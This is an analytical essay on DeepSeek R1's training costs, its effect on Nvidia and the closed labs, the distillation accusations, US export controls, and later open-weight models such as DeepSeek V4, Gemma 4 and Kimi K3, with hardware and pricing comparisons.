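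The efficiency was real, too. *Rethinking LLM Advancement* (2025) compares V3 with Llama 3.1 405B, which took 30.84 million GPU-hours to train, 11 times as many as V3, even though it used the better H100 and was no stronger. The two models were trained on similar amounts of text, so most of the gap probably comes from V3's mixture-of-experts design, which uses only 37 billion of its parameters for each token, about an eleventh as many as Llama uses.

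But the $5.6 million covers only part of the cost of creating V3. DeepSeek says in its report that the figure leaves out earlier research and trial runs. It also leaves out salaries, and it counts rent for the chips rather than their purchase price. Patel and colleagues give the example of multi-head latent attention, a technique that cuts the memory needed to keep track of a conversation by about 93%. A team spent several months developing it, and none of that work is in the figure. The investor Gavin Baker, quoted in McKenna (2025), *Everyone is freaking out about Chinese AI startup DeepSeek*, thought a $6 million run could produce a model like R1 only if the lab had already spent hundreds of millions on research.

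Patel and colleagues also believed that DeepSeek and its parent, the hedge fund High-Flyer, had access to about 50,000 Nvidia chips of the H100's generation, including about 10,000 H800s and 10,000 H100s. They estimated that the servers cost about $1.6 billion and that operating them cost $944 million, but they were "confident" only that spending on chips exceeded $500 million. High-Flyer had set up DeepSeek in May 2023 specifically to work on AI, and the company had about 150 employees, so Delaney's description of R1 as a hedge fund's "side project" does not fit.

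The estimate soon led to an error in the other direction, when TechSpot reported that DeepSeek's "true costs" were $1.6 billion, as if that were the price of the model. The servers also handled High-Flyer's trading, DeepSeek's other research and the public's questions, and they would remain available for the next model. For an investor, the larger number is more useful for judging what it takes to compete with OpenAI, and the smaller one for judging how much computing a good model needs. At the same rent, Llama's GPU-hours would cost $62 million.

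If the later disclosure is accurate, R1's training needed only 512 chips at a time, a quarter of the cluster that trained V3. That would mean Patel and colleagues were wrong to argue that DeepSeek had kept quiet about how much computing R1 took because the figure would reveal a larger stock of chips.

### R1 on a few Macs

Delaney says that "someone got DeepSeek running on a few Apple M2 Ultras" and that this was the full model, which he rounds up to 680 billion parameters. The demonstration was real, and Willison's *Run DeepSeek R1 or V3 with MLX Distributed* links to Awni Hannun's instructions for using MLX, Apple's machine-learning software, to split the model across several Macs. At four bits per parameter, R1 needs about 450 GB of memory. Three Mac Studios with M2 Ultra chips and 192 GB each provide 576 GB and cost $16,797 in total ($5,599 each).

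Macs suit the job because their processors share one large pool of memory, while Nvidia's best gaming card had 32 GB. R1's design also helps, because it uses only 37 billion active parameters for each token. A computer has to read the active parameters from memory to write each token, so memory speed usually limits how fast it writes, as Willison explains in a later post. R1's active parameters take up about 21 GB at 4.5 bits each. The M3 Ultra, Apple's next chip, reads 819 GB a second, so it could write at most 39 tokens a second.

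Actual speeds were lower. In March 2025, Hardware Corner reported that a single M3 Ultra with 512 GB of memory ran an updated V3, which is the same size as R1, at more than 20 tokens a second. Spreading the model over smaller machines can make it much slower. In EXO Labs' *Running DeepSeek V3 671B on M4 Mac Mini Cluster*, eight Mac Minis ran V3 at 5.37 tokens a second. The same cluster ran two smaller models more slowly, Llama 3.3 70B at 3.89 tokens a second and Llama 3.1 405B at 0.88.

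Twenty tokens a second is faster than most people read, but R1's reasoning on an average contest problem runs to nearly 8,800 tokens, which would take about seven minutes at that speed. On the Mac Minis it would take 27 minutes. Memory also limits the length of a conversation. MacStories' *Testing DeepSeek R1-0528 on the M3 Ultra Mac Studio* reports that a later version of R1 loaded on a 512 GB machine only with a context window of 32,000 tokens, compared with its maximum of 163,840.

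At $16,797, the three Macs are "relatively cheap" compared with a server with eight H100s, which would cost about $240,000 for the chips alone. They are still a poor way to save money. If they wrote 20 tokens a second without a break for three years, they would produce about 1.9 billion tokens at nearly $9 per million before electricity, while DeepSeek charged $2.19 per million. A data centre is cheaper because each chip answers many people at once, so each read of the parameters serves all of them.

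The Macs are useful to someone who wants privacy or independence from any provider. They posed little threat to Nvidia, because most users would choose the cheaper tokens from data centres.

### Nvidia's own moat

Nvidia also had a moat, which the video describes fairly well. Delaney says Nvidia had "basically a monopoly" on AI training for a decade and gives three reasons: better Linux drivers than its rival AMD, the CUDA software, and the equipment to connect large numbers of chips. CUDA is Nvidia's platform for programming its chips. Programmers have built a huge amount of AI software on it, which a company has to replace or adapt if it switches to another chip. The connections matter because thousands of chips have to exchange results throughout training.

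In Stratechery, Thompson names the same two main advantages, software and connections between chips, but also explains how DeepSeek partly got around the H800's slow connections. These would have held up training, so DeepSeek's engineers set aside 20 of the 132 processing units on each chip to manage communication. CUDA doesn't allow this, so they had to write in PTX, a lower-level language for Nvidia chips. American labs had rarely done such work because buying more or better chips was easier.

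The video doesn't mention DeepSeek's use of PTX, which sits beneath CUDA. DeepSeek showed that clever programming could replace some expensive hardware, but it still depended on Nvidia because PTX runs only on Nvidia chips.

CUDA was probably less of an obstacle for the largest buyers than Delaney suggests. Arpu's *The Wrong Nvidia Moat* agrees that it matters greatly to ordinary developers and start-ups, but notes that OpenAI had built its own programming language, Triton, for tighter control over the chips. CUDA is also less of an obstacle to running a model than to training one. Hannun's Macs ran R1 without Nvidia software, and Thompson thought a single AMD chip might be enough to run some models.

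Nvidia's advantage in connecting chips has held up better, even for R1. SemiAnalysis' *DeepSeek R1 · Performance per Dollar* compares the H100 with the GB200 NVL72, a later Nvidia system that joins 72 chips. At 54 tokens a second for each user, the newer system runs R1 for $0.082 per million tokens, compared with $0.59 on H100s. The lower cost, which comes from faster chips as well as the connections, gave companies running R1 a reason to buy Nvidia's most expensive product.

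### Do cheaper models mean fewer chips?

A free competitor such as DeepSeek could take OpenAI's customers or force down its prices while Nvidia sold as many chips as before, because DeepSeek also uses Nvidia's chips. Fireship instead assumes in the video that OpenAI and Nvidia would decline together.

Demand for chips depends on how many more answers people ask for when answers become cheaper. Suppose a new technique cuts the computing needed for each answer by 90%. If people ask for the same number of answers, demand falls by 90%. If they ask for ten times as many, it stays the same, and if they ask for twenty times as many, it doubles. Economists call this last outcome the Jevons paradox, after William Stanley Jevons, who observed in 1865 that more efficient steam engines had led Britain to burn more coal.

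Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, cited the paradox on social media during the sell-off and predicted that AI's use would "skyrocket". Thompson agreed, but suspected that Nadella meant the message for the stock market. Patel and colleagues considered the paradox "overhyped" but closer to the truth than the panic was, because demand for the new models was already affecting the price of H100s and H200s. Nothing guaranteed that use would grow fast enough, however, so an investor in January 2025 could reasonably have doubted the forecast.

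Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, gave a different answer in a February interview, reported in Nolan (2025), *Jensen Huang says investors got it wrong over DeepSeek stock selloff*. He said investors imagined AI as one big training run followed by cheap use. He thought they had overlooked post-training, in which a lab teaches a finished base model to reason, and the computing that a reasoning model uses on each question.

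Huang had an interest in saying so, and R1 supports only half of the argument. Its post-training took little compute, about 5% of V3's GPU-hours. But R1 generated about 12 times as many tokens as GPT-4o on the same contest problems. If a model gives better answers by generating more tokens, its owner has a reason to buy more chips, even if training it took little compute.

Thompson thought that Nvidia would survive but that companies selling access to models through an API were the most exposed, and called Anthropic "probably the biggest loser of the weekend". These companies' prices included a large profit margin, which Thompson wrote was "going away". In an interview that Thompson quotes, DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, had similarly said that "moats created by closed source are temporary". Liang considered the company's real moat to be its staff and what they learned. Patel and colleagues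 thought DeepSeek was selling R1 at cost to win customers, which would make its prices a poor guide to what a business could charge for long. Even so, selling at cost can do just as much damage to the closed labs while it lasts.

### The next two years

Nvidia's shares had recovered most of their losses by the time of Huang's interview, and in October 2025 it became the first company worth $5 trillion. For the quarter that ended on 25 October 2026, Nvidia reported revenue of $115.8 billion, up 103% from a year earlier, including $107.6 billion from data centres. It kept nearly 75% of its revenue after the direct costs of its products, so it was not cutting prices to keep customers. Xinhua's *Nvidia's Q3 revenue surges 103 pct as AI demand drives growth* (2026) gives a profit of $65.3 billion and a revenue forecast of about $130 billion for the next quarter.

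That forecast assumes no sales of data-centre AI chips to China, according to secwatch.observer's *Nvidia Q3 FY27 revenue $115.8B, up 103% YoY* (2026), a summary of the company's filing. Nvidia had also raised its commitments to buy supplies from $279 billion to $390 billion because it expected further growth. In the filing, Nvidia announced a deal to buy Hugging Face, the website where developers share open-weight models. Developers had downloaded R1 from the site 10.9 million times by September 2025.

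Nvidia's shares crashed again in November 2026, for a reason unrelated to DeepSeek. *Jensen Huang, an architect of the AI boom, resigns as Nvidia CEO* (Mills, 2026) reports that Huang resigned on 12 November after a scandal over his private life. The shares fell almost 33%, then rose about 29% when the board reinstated him on 23 November, according to *Nvidia reverses course, reinstating Jensen Huang as CEO* (Dotson, 2026). Together, the two moves left the shares about 14% below their starting price.

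Sales on this scale show that efficiency did not reduce demand, though they do not prove that efficiency caused it, since the models also became far more useful. *AI Value Capture* (Nishball, Patel and Cheang, 2026) found that better software alone raised the output of one Nvidia chip running R1 from about 1,000 tokens a second to about 14,000. Customers could have used such gains to buy fewer chips, but the rent for an H100, by then an old chip, rose 40% between October 2025 and May 2026.

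The sceptics were right about prices. *Who Captures the Value If AI Inference Becomes Cheap?*, by lesbarclays, cites a J.P. Morgan comparison in which the price of a million tokens fell from $37.50 for GPT-4 in March 2023 to $0.14 for GPT-5 Nano, a small OpenAI model, in August 2025. For a while they seemed right about margins too. Nishball and colleagues say that until the end of 2025, AI profits went to suppliers of chips, power and memory, while model makers earned very little on their models.

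The labs' margins then rose. Anthropic cut the price of its Opus models by two thirds in November 2025, but its costs fell faster. Nishball and colleagues estimate that its margin on running its models went from 38% to over 70% in the first months of 2026, while its annualised revenue grew from $9 billion to more than $44 billion. They credit agents, which made each token worth more to businesses. Their firm, which sells research to investors, was also a heavy user of Claude, spending at a rate of up to $10.95 million a year. OpenAI's margin had also reached about 70%, according to lesbarclays.

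Free competitors did not prevent this. Kimi K2.6, a Chinese open-weight model, cost $4 per million output tokens when Opus cost $25, yet Nishball and colleagues saw "very little downward pressure" on Opus from it. Their reasons were that open models were still noticeably worse at real work and that chips were so scarce that no single lab could serve everyone. The video's argument is weakest on the first point. Delaney reasoned from a moment when the best model a customer could use was nearly free, but the closed labs kept releasing better ones, and businesses paid extra for them.

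His frightened investor still doesn't have a complete answer. These margins cover the cost of running models but not the cost of research or of training the next model, which a lab has to keep paying if customers are paying only for its lead.

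## The copying accusation, export controls and later open models

Within two days of the crash, OpenAI accused DeepSeek of copying its models through distillation, which means training a model on another model's answers. Delaney covered the accusation at the end of January 2025, in his third video on R1.

A machine-written summary of the video *DeepSeek stole our tech... says OpenAI* lists the accusation, suspicious data traffic that Microsoft had observed, and the lack of concrete evidence. Parts of the summary are garbled. One line mixes up keystrokes with CUDA, apparently because Delaney separately discussed DeepSeek's privacy policy and its use of PTX instead of CUDA. The policy let the company record users' typing patterns and store their data in China, which matters to people who use the app but not to those who run the weights on their own machines.

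### The evidence for copying

David Sacks, President Trump's adviser on AI and cryptocurrency, told Fox News that there was "substantial evidence" of distillation, but Fortune (2025) noted that he gave no details. OpenAI told the Financial Times that it also had evidence, but *Did DeepSeek copy ChatGPT to make new AI chatbot?* (AP News, 2025) reported that neither had disclosed anything specific. Bloomberg published the most concrete claim, that Microsoft's security researchers had seen people they linked to DeepSeek taking large amounts of data through OpenAI's API in autumn 2024. A company's logs can show who requested answers and how many they received, but not whether anyone trained a model on them.

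OpenAI's complaint concerned a large set of responses from GPT-4o, according to Princeton CITP's *It Wasn't Me*, an account of discussions among the university's technology-policy scholars. Such responses could have helped DeepSeek's V3 learn to chat, but they would have been much less useful for teaching R1 to reason at length, because GPT-4o didn't reason that way and OpenAI hid o1's chain of thought.

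Guo and colleagues responded to the accusation in the *Nature* version of their paper, writing that V3-Base had learned from ordinary web pages and e-books, some of which contained text by OpenAI's models, and that they had not deliberately added synthetic text. Their experiment with an older Qwen model also suggests that the reinforcement-learning method didn't depend on copied reasoning. This doesn't rule out distillation elsewhere in DeepSeek's work, but it makes it unlikely that R1's reasoning was simply copied from OpenAI's models.

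The newsletter TheWhiteBox suggested that distillation would explain V3's very low training cost. Training on good answers from a stronger model could explain why V3 was so capable for the amount of computing it used, and it would have saved DeepSeek the cost of producing its own examples. But it would not explain the low number of GPU-hours, which doesn't depend on who wrote the training text.

Many people found the complaint funny. 404 Media accused OpenAI of hypocrisy in the headline *OpenAI Furious DeepSeek Might Have Stolen All the Data OpenAI Stole*, and Gizmodo's *OpenAI Claims DeepSeek Plagiarized Its Plagiarism Machine* cited OpenAI's admission that ChatGPT could not exist without copyrighted material. The charge is fair, but OpenAI's use of other people's books doesn't determine whether DeepSeek broke an agreement.

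"Stole" may still be the wrong word for this. Winston & Strawn's *Is AI Distillation By DeepSeek IP Theft?* (2025) examines the question. OpenAI's terms give users the rights to the answers they receive but forbid using them to build competing models. American copyright law protects only human authorship, so OpenAI would struggle to claim copyright in the answers. It has a better case for breach of contract, but only against whoever accepted the terms, and it would have to enforce any judgment against a company in Hangzhou.

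By 2026 the labs were making more detailed accusations. In February OpenAI told the House of Representatives' committee on China that DeepSeek staff had got around its access restrictions by using third-party services that hid the source of their requests. Later that month Anthropic accused three Chinese labs of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to have 16 million exchanges with its model Claude. It attributed 13 million of them to MiniMax, 3.4 million to Moonshot and just over 150,000 to DeepSeek. Even DeepSeek's smaller number could matter for training, because the main fine-tuning stage of R1 used only about 800,000 samples. Anthropic also said that some of DeepSeek's prompts asked Claude to write out the reasoning behind finished answers.

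In April the White House's science adviser, Michael Kratsios, accused foreign groups, mainly in China, of distilling American models on an industrial scale. He promised to share intelligence with the labs and to look for ways to hold the groups accountable. These accusations are better documented than the accusation Delaney covered, but they mostly concern later models. OpenAI has still not published evidence that DeepSeek built R1 by copying.

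### How the January videos portray China

Delaney's videos are friendly towards Chinese AI. In the first, from The Code Report, he credits R1 to the country, saying "China released" it and "China gave the world a gift", although DeepSeek is a private company. The gift line is part of a joke about TikTok. Six days later, in the GoTranscript text, he quotes the American investor Marc Andreessen calling R1 "a profound gift to the world", this time as serious praise. He adds that "the Chinese are really crushing it right now" and gives Tencent's Hunyuan3D, which generates 3D objects, as a second example. He welcomes it after "years failing to get good at Blender".

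He also reports that people are calling R1 "the Sputnik moment", after the Soviet satellite that shocked the United States in 1957. He says America took over a decade to make its comeback by "filming a man on the moon in Nevada", and immediately makes clear he is joking. The comparison fits the surprise R1 caused but not much else. The Soviet Union put a satellite in orbit before the United States did, whereas DeepSeek released R1 months after OpenAI released o1. DeepSeek also published its weights and most of its method, so American labs could use its improvements straight away.

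The only criticism of China is a joke about censorship. Delaney says R1 passes his vibe test "as long as you don't ask it what happened on April 15th, 1989". On that day the reformist politician Hu Yaobang died, and mourners began to gather in Beijing's Tiananmen Square. Chinese censors most want to suppress the army's killing of protesters, which happened on the night of 3 June and the following morning.

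The joke has a serious basis, because Chinese rules require public chatbots to follow the government's line. DeepSeek's app refused such questions, and training had put some of the same evasions into the weights. But users can retrain open weights, and in February 2025 the American search company Perplexity released R1 1776, a version fine-tuned to answer questions on about 300 topics censored in China. The ability to retrain a model in this way is a strong argument for open weights, and Delaney could have made it with the same joke.

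### Export controls, the missing subject

Neither the 21 January script nor the 27 January one mentions US export controls, which limit the sale of advanced chips to China. The summary of the third video doesn't list them as a topic. Without that context, a viewer can't tell why DeepSeek trained on an odd version of Nvidia's H100, or why its engineers worked so hard to get around slow connections between chips.

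In October 2022 the United States restricted chips that were both very fast and able to exchange at least 600 GB of data a second with other chips. Nvidia's H100 could exchange 900 GB a second, so the company made the H800 for China, with similar computing speed but a connection speed of 400 GB a second, just as it had made the A800 to replace the older A100. In October 2023 the government dropped the connection-speed limit and restricted computing power directly, which ended legal sales of the H800. Nvidia responded with the H20, which has much less computing power but plenty of fast memory, so it is poor for training but good for running finished models.

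DeepSeek could therefore have bought its H800s legally. Its parent, High-Flyer, had also collected about 10,000 A100s before the first export controls, and DeepSeek later acknowledged using A100s for early experiments. The 10,000 H100s that Patel and colleagues thought the company could use are harder to explain, because Nvidia could never legally sell them to China without a licence.

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, argued in an essay that January that R1 made the case for controls stronger. Amodei's reasoning was roughly this:

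1. Better methods steadily cut the cost of reaching a given level of ability, by about four times a year on his estimate. V3 was close to that trend, matching American models 7 to 10 months older at a lower cost.
2. Labs don't pocket these savings. They spend them on stronger models, so total spending keeps rising.
3. Amodei expected AI that surpasses nearly all people at nearly everything to need millions of chips, perhaps by 2026 or 2027.
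4. China could smuggle or stockpile tens of thousands of chips but not millions, so controls could still decide whether it built such systems at the same time as the United States.

Amodei also wanted the government to ban the H20. Anthropic competes with DeepSeek, so he had a commercial interest in the policy, and TheWhiteBox called his position a "Cold War Escalation". But his argument doesn't depend on R1 being bad or its cost figures being false. Its third step is the weakest because it rests on a forecast of how much computing the most important systems will need.

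Opponents answer that the controls led Chinese labs to learn to work without the restricted chips. DeepSeek's work in PTX supports this argument, since a company with unlimited H100s would have had less reason to do it. A shortage of chips also gives a lab a reason to publish its weights. A company without enough chips to serve users worldwide can let foreign data centres run its model and still gain users, reputation and recruits.

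The two arguments are compatible. A shortage can make engineers more inventive and still leave their company with less computing power than its rivals. Once DeepSeek had published its techniques, American labs could apply them on far more chips.

### DeepSeek V4 and Huawei

DeepSeek's next major model, V4, gave both sides more evidence. DeepSeek released it as a preview on 24 April 2026, 15 months after R1. *DeepSeek V4* (Willison, 2026) describes two mixture-of-experts models under the MIT licence. V4-Pro has 1.6 trillion parameters, with 49 billion active for each token, and V4-Flash has 284 billion, with 13 billion active. Willison thought Pro was the largest open-weight model yet.

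The chips drew as much attention as the V4 model itself. *DeepSeek unveils its newest model at rock-bottom prices* (Gordon, 2026) reports "full support" from Huawei, whose Ascend chips are China's main alternative to Nvidia's. A company that can run V4 on Ascend chips needs CUDA less, so Huawei's support threatens Nvidia's position in China more directly than R1 did.

But running a model is easier than training one. The Financial Times reported in August 2025 that DeepSeek had tried and failed to train a successor to R1 on Ascend chips, and had gone back to Nvidia's for training. Insiders quoted in ChinaTalk's *DeepSeek V4* also describe a serious training failure in mid-2025, when the company had to readapt to different chips. They say a lack of computing power and cash was the main reason DeepSeek postponed teaching V4 to generate images and other media. In February 2026 a senior American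 official told Reuters, without giving public proof, that DeepSeek had trained its upcoming model on Nvidia's Blackwell chips, which the export controls keep out of China.

At launch, DeepSeek said that a shortage of high-end computing limited how many people it could serve with V4-Pro, and that the price should fall once Huawei shipped new systems later in the year. The shortage fits Amodei's view that the controls were working, although V4's design fits the opposing view. DeepSeek reported that with a million tokens of context, V4-Pro needs 27% of its predecessor's computation per token and a tenth of the memory for tracking the conversation.

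The result disappointed people who had expected another R1. Trivium China judged in *DeepSeek's latest model underwhelms* (2026) that the model clearly lagged the leading American models and might not even beat the best Chinese ones. But it still counted the model as progress for China because of its integration with domestic chips and its economical design.

Washington had meanwhile loosened the rules. It stopped H20 sales to China in April 2025 but allowed them again that summer. In January 2026 the Commerce Department began to consider sales of the H200, a much stronger chip, case by case, while Blackwell chips remained off limits. Even the permitted chips might not sell, because Beijing was pressing companies to buy Chinese ones.

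### The Gemma 4 video of 8 April 2026

Two weeks before V4, Fireship covered Google's Gemma 4 family, which includes a model that fits on a gaming card. According to daily.dev's summary of the video, *Google just casually disrupted the open-source AI narrative…*, the narrator praises the Apache 2.0 licence as making Gemma truly free and open source. The licence is an improvement on the custom terms of earlier Gemma models, but Google did not release the training data, so Gemma 4 is strictly an open-weight family. Another big American lab, OpenAI, had already released its gpt-oss models under Apache 2.0 in August 2025.

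The largest Gemma 4 is a 20 GB download and ran on an RTX 4090 at about 10 tokens a second. The video contrasts it with Kimi K2.5, from the Beijing company Moonshot AI. Willison (2026) writes in *Kimi K2.5* that the model belongs to a family with a trillion parameters, so at 4.5 bits each its weights take up more than 560 GB.

An RTX 4090 should generate more than ten tokens a second. It reads about 1,000 GB a second from its memory, enough in principle for 50 tokens a second with a 20 GB model. The software probably moved part of the work to the computer's slower main memory because the weights left only 4 GB for everything else. A smaller context window or slightly coarser quantisation might have made the model run several times faster.

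The video attributes Gemma's small size to two techniques, but neither explains the 20 GB download. Google uses the first, per-layer embeddings, in the phone-sized versions, not in the 31B model. Google designed the second, TurboQuant, mainly to compress the key-value cache, the running record a model keeps of a conversation. The summary instead describes TurboQuant as a way of compressing weights.

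For every earlier token, the model stores lists of numbers called keys and values. To write a new token, it produces another list, the query, and multiplies it with each key to decide how much attention that token deserves. In a long conversation, the stored lists can take up more memory than the weights. TurboQuant compresses each list in two steps:

1. It rotates the list at random, which spreads the information evenly across the numbers, so that one simple rounding rule works for all of them.
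2. It takes the rounding error that remains, multiplies it by random numbers and keeps only whether each result is positive or negative, at a cost of one bit each.

The second step corrects the scores on average. If q is the query, r the remaining error in a key and S a table of m rows of random numbers, then:

q · r ≈ √(π/2) × (length of r ÷ m) × (Sq · signs of Sr)

The estimate is imprecise for any single key, but it isn't systematically too high or too low. Google reported that the cache shrank at least sixfold. The polar coordinates and sign bits mentioned in the video come from Google's research, but the video applies them to the wrong part of the model.

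There is also no sign that TurboQuant was used in the test. Pinggy's *TurboQuant for Efficient LLMs and How Gemma 4 Utilizes It* (2026) notes that Google announced the technique on 24 March and Gemma 4 separately on 2 April, and TechInformed found no plan from Google to put TurboQuant into products. A developer's Hugging Face page for a TurboQuant version of Gemma warns that standard programs such as Ollama don't support it. NVIDIA's *From RTX to Spark* measured Gemma's speed using an ordinary four-bit format. That kind of quantisation explains the small download, since 31 billion parameters take up 62 GB at 16 bits but only 15.5 to 19.4 GB at four to five bits.

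The video's practical message was still sound. Small open models kept improving. In August, Willison called Alibaba's Qwen 3.8 27B, also released under Apache 2.0, "truly astonishing", though he complained that it overthinks by default.

### Kimi K3 as a second test

Moonshot released Kimi K3 on 16 July 2026, providing another test of the argument of January 2025. Gordon (2026), in Fortune, quotes Moonshot's claim that K3 performed "competitively" with Anthropic's Fable 5, then the most advanced model widely available. K3 came third on the Intelligence Index of the testing firm Artificial Analysis, ahead of every other open model. Ji and Pedone report in *Meet Kimi K3, the newest Chinese AI model haunting Silicon Valley* that it also took first place on a leaderboard for building web pages. That leaderboard resembles Delaney's own Svelte test, but it collects votes from many people.

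K3 was therefore at least as close in quality to the best public model as R1 had been. But R1 was also cheap, and its admirers could run it on a few Macs. The table compares the open models by download size and by the number of 24 GB cards, like Delaney's, needed to hold the weights. The figures for R1 and Gemma are for the quantised versions that Ollama offers.

| Model | Parameters (active) | Download | 24 GB cards | Launch price per million output tokens |
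|---|---|---|---|---|
| R1, January 2025 | 671B (37B) | 404 GB | 17 | $2.19 |
| Gemma 4 31B, April 2026 | 31B (all) | 20 GB | 1 | – |
| DeepSeek V4-Flash, April 2026 | 284B (13B) | 160 GB | 7 | $0.28 |
| DeepSeek V4-Pro, April 2026 | 1.6T (49B) | 865 GB | 37 | $3.48 |
| Kimi K3, July 2026 | 2.8T (about 50B) | about 1.6 TB | 67 | $15 |

The files listed with Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3* total about 1.6 TB (96 files of about 17 GB each). Three servers with eight H100s each could hold the model, as could four Mac Studios with 512 GB of memory each. The four Mac Studios would have cost about $38,000 in total at their original price, and few developers would call that consumer hardware.

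K3's price is an even bigger change. R1 cost a twenty-seventh as much as o1. mtslive notes in *7/16* that K3 costs about the same as Anthropic's mid-range Sonnet, at $3 per million input tokens and $15 per million output tokens. Anthropic's Opus cost $25 per million output tokens that spring, less than twice as much. Other companies can host K3 and undercut Moonshot, but they have to pay for the same large servers. Moonshot, a Chinese lab with a model near the frontier, had decided it could charge nearly frontier prices, the opposite of what Delaney's frightened investor expected.

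The launch still worried the closed labs' supporters. Gordon noted that businesses were already questioning what they paid Anthropic and OpenAI. Axios' *China's open-weight Kimi model stuns AI world with frontier-level results* (2026) quotes an observer who thought the American labs were "clearly worried", since their chief executives would otherwise have little reason to lobby against open-weight models. Axios also cautioned that K3 had been out for only hours and early demonstrations might overstate its reliability. Nvidia's sales did not suffer in the following quarter.

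Estimates of how far open models trail closed ones depend on who measures the gap and how. In October 2025 Epoch AI put the average lag at about three months. DeepSeek estimated that V4-Pro was three to six months behind the best closed models, while the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation estimated about eight months, using tests that included some unpublished ones. Labs can tune their models for public tests, deliberately or not, so the longer estimate is probably closer to what a customer would notice. K3 narrowed the gap in July, at least on public tests. All these comparisons leave out models that closed labs have built but not released.

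Chinese labs have also begun selling access to some models before publishing the weights. DeepSeek released R1's weights immediately, but Moonshot sold access to K3 first and promised the weights within 11 days. In August, DeepSeek also sold access to an update to V4-Pro first. *DeepSeek V4 Pro 0813 (on OpenRouter)* (Willison, 2026) initially found the update only as a paid service, and the 893 GB of weights appeared later. In November, Willison reported that another Chinese model, GLM 5.4, had launched with only a promise to release the weights "responsibly" later.
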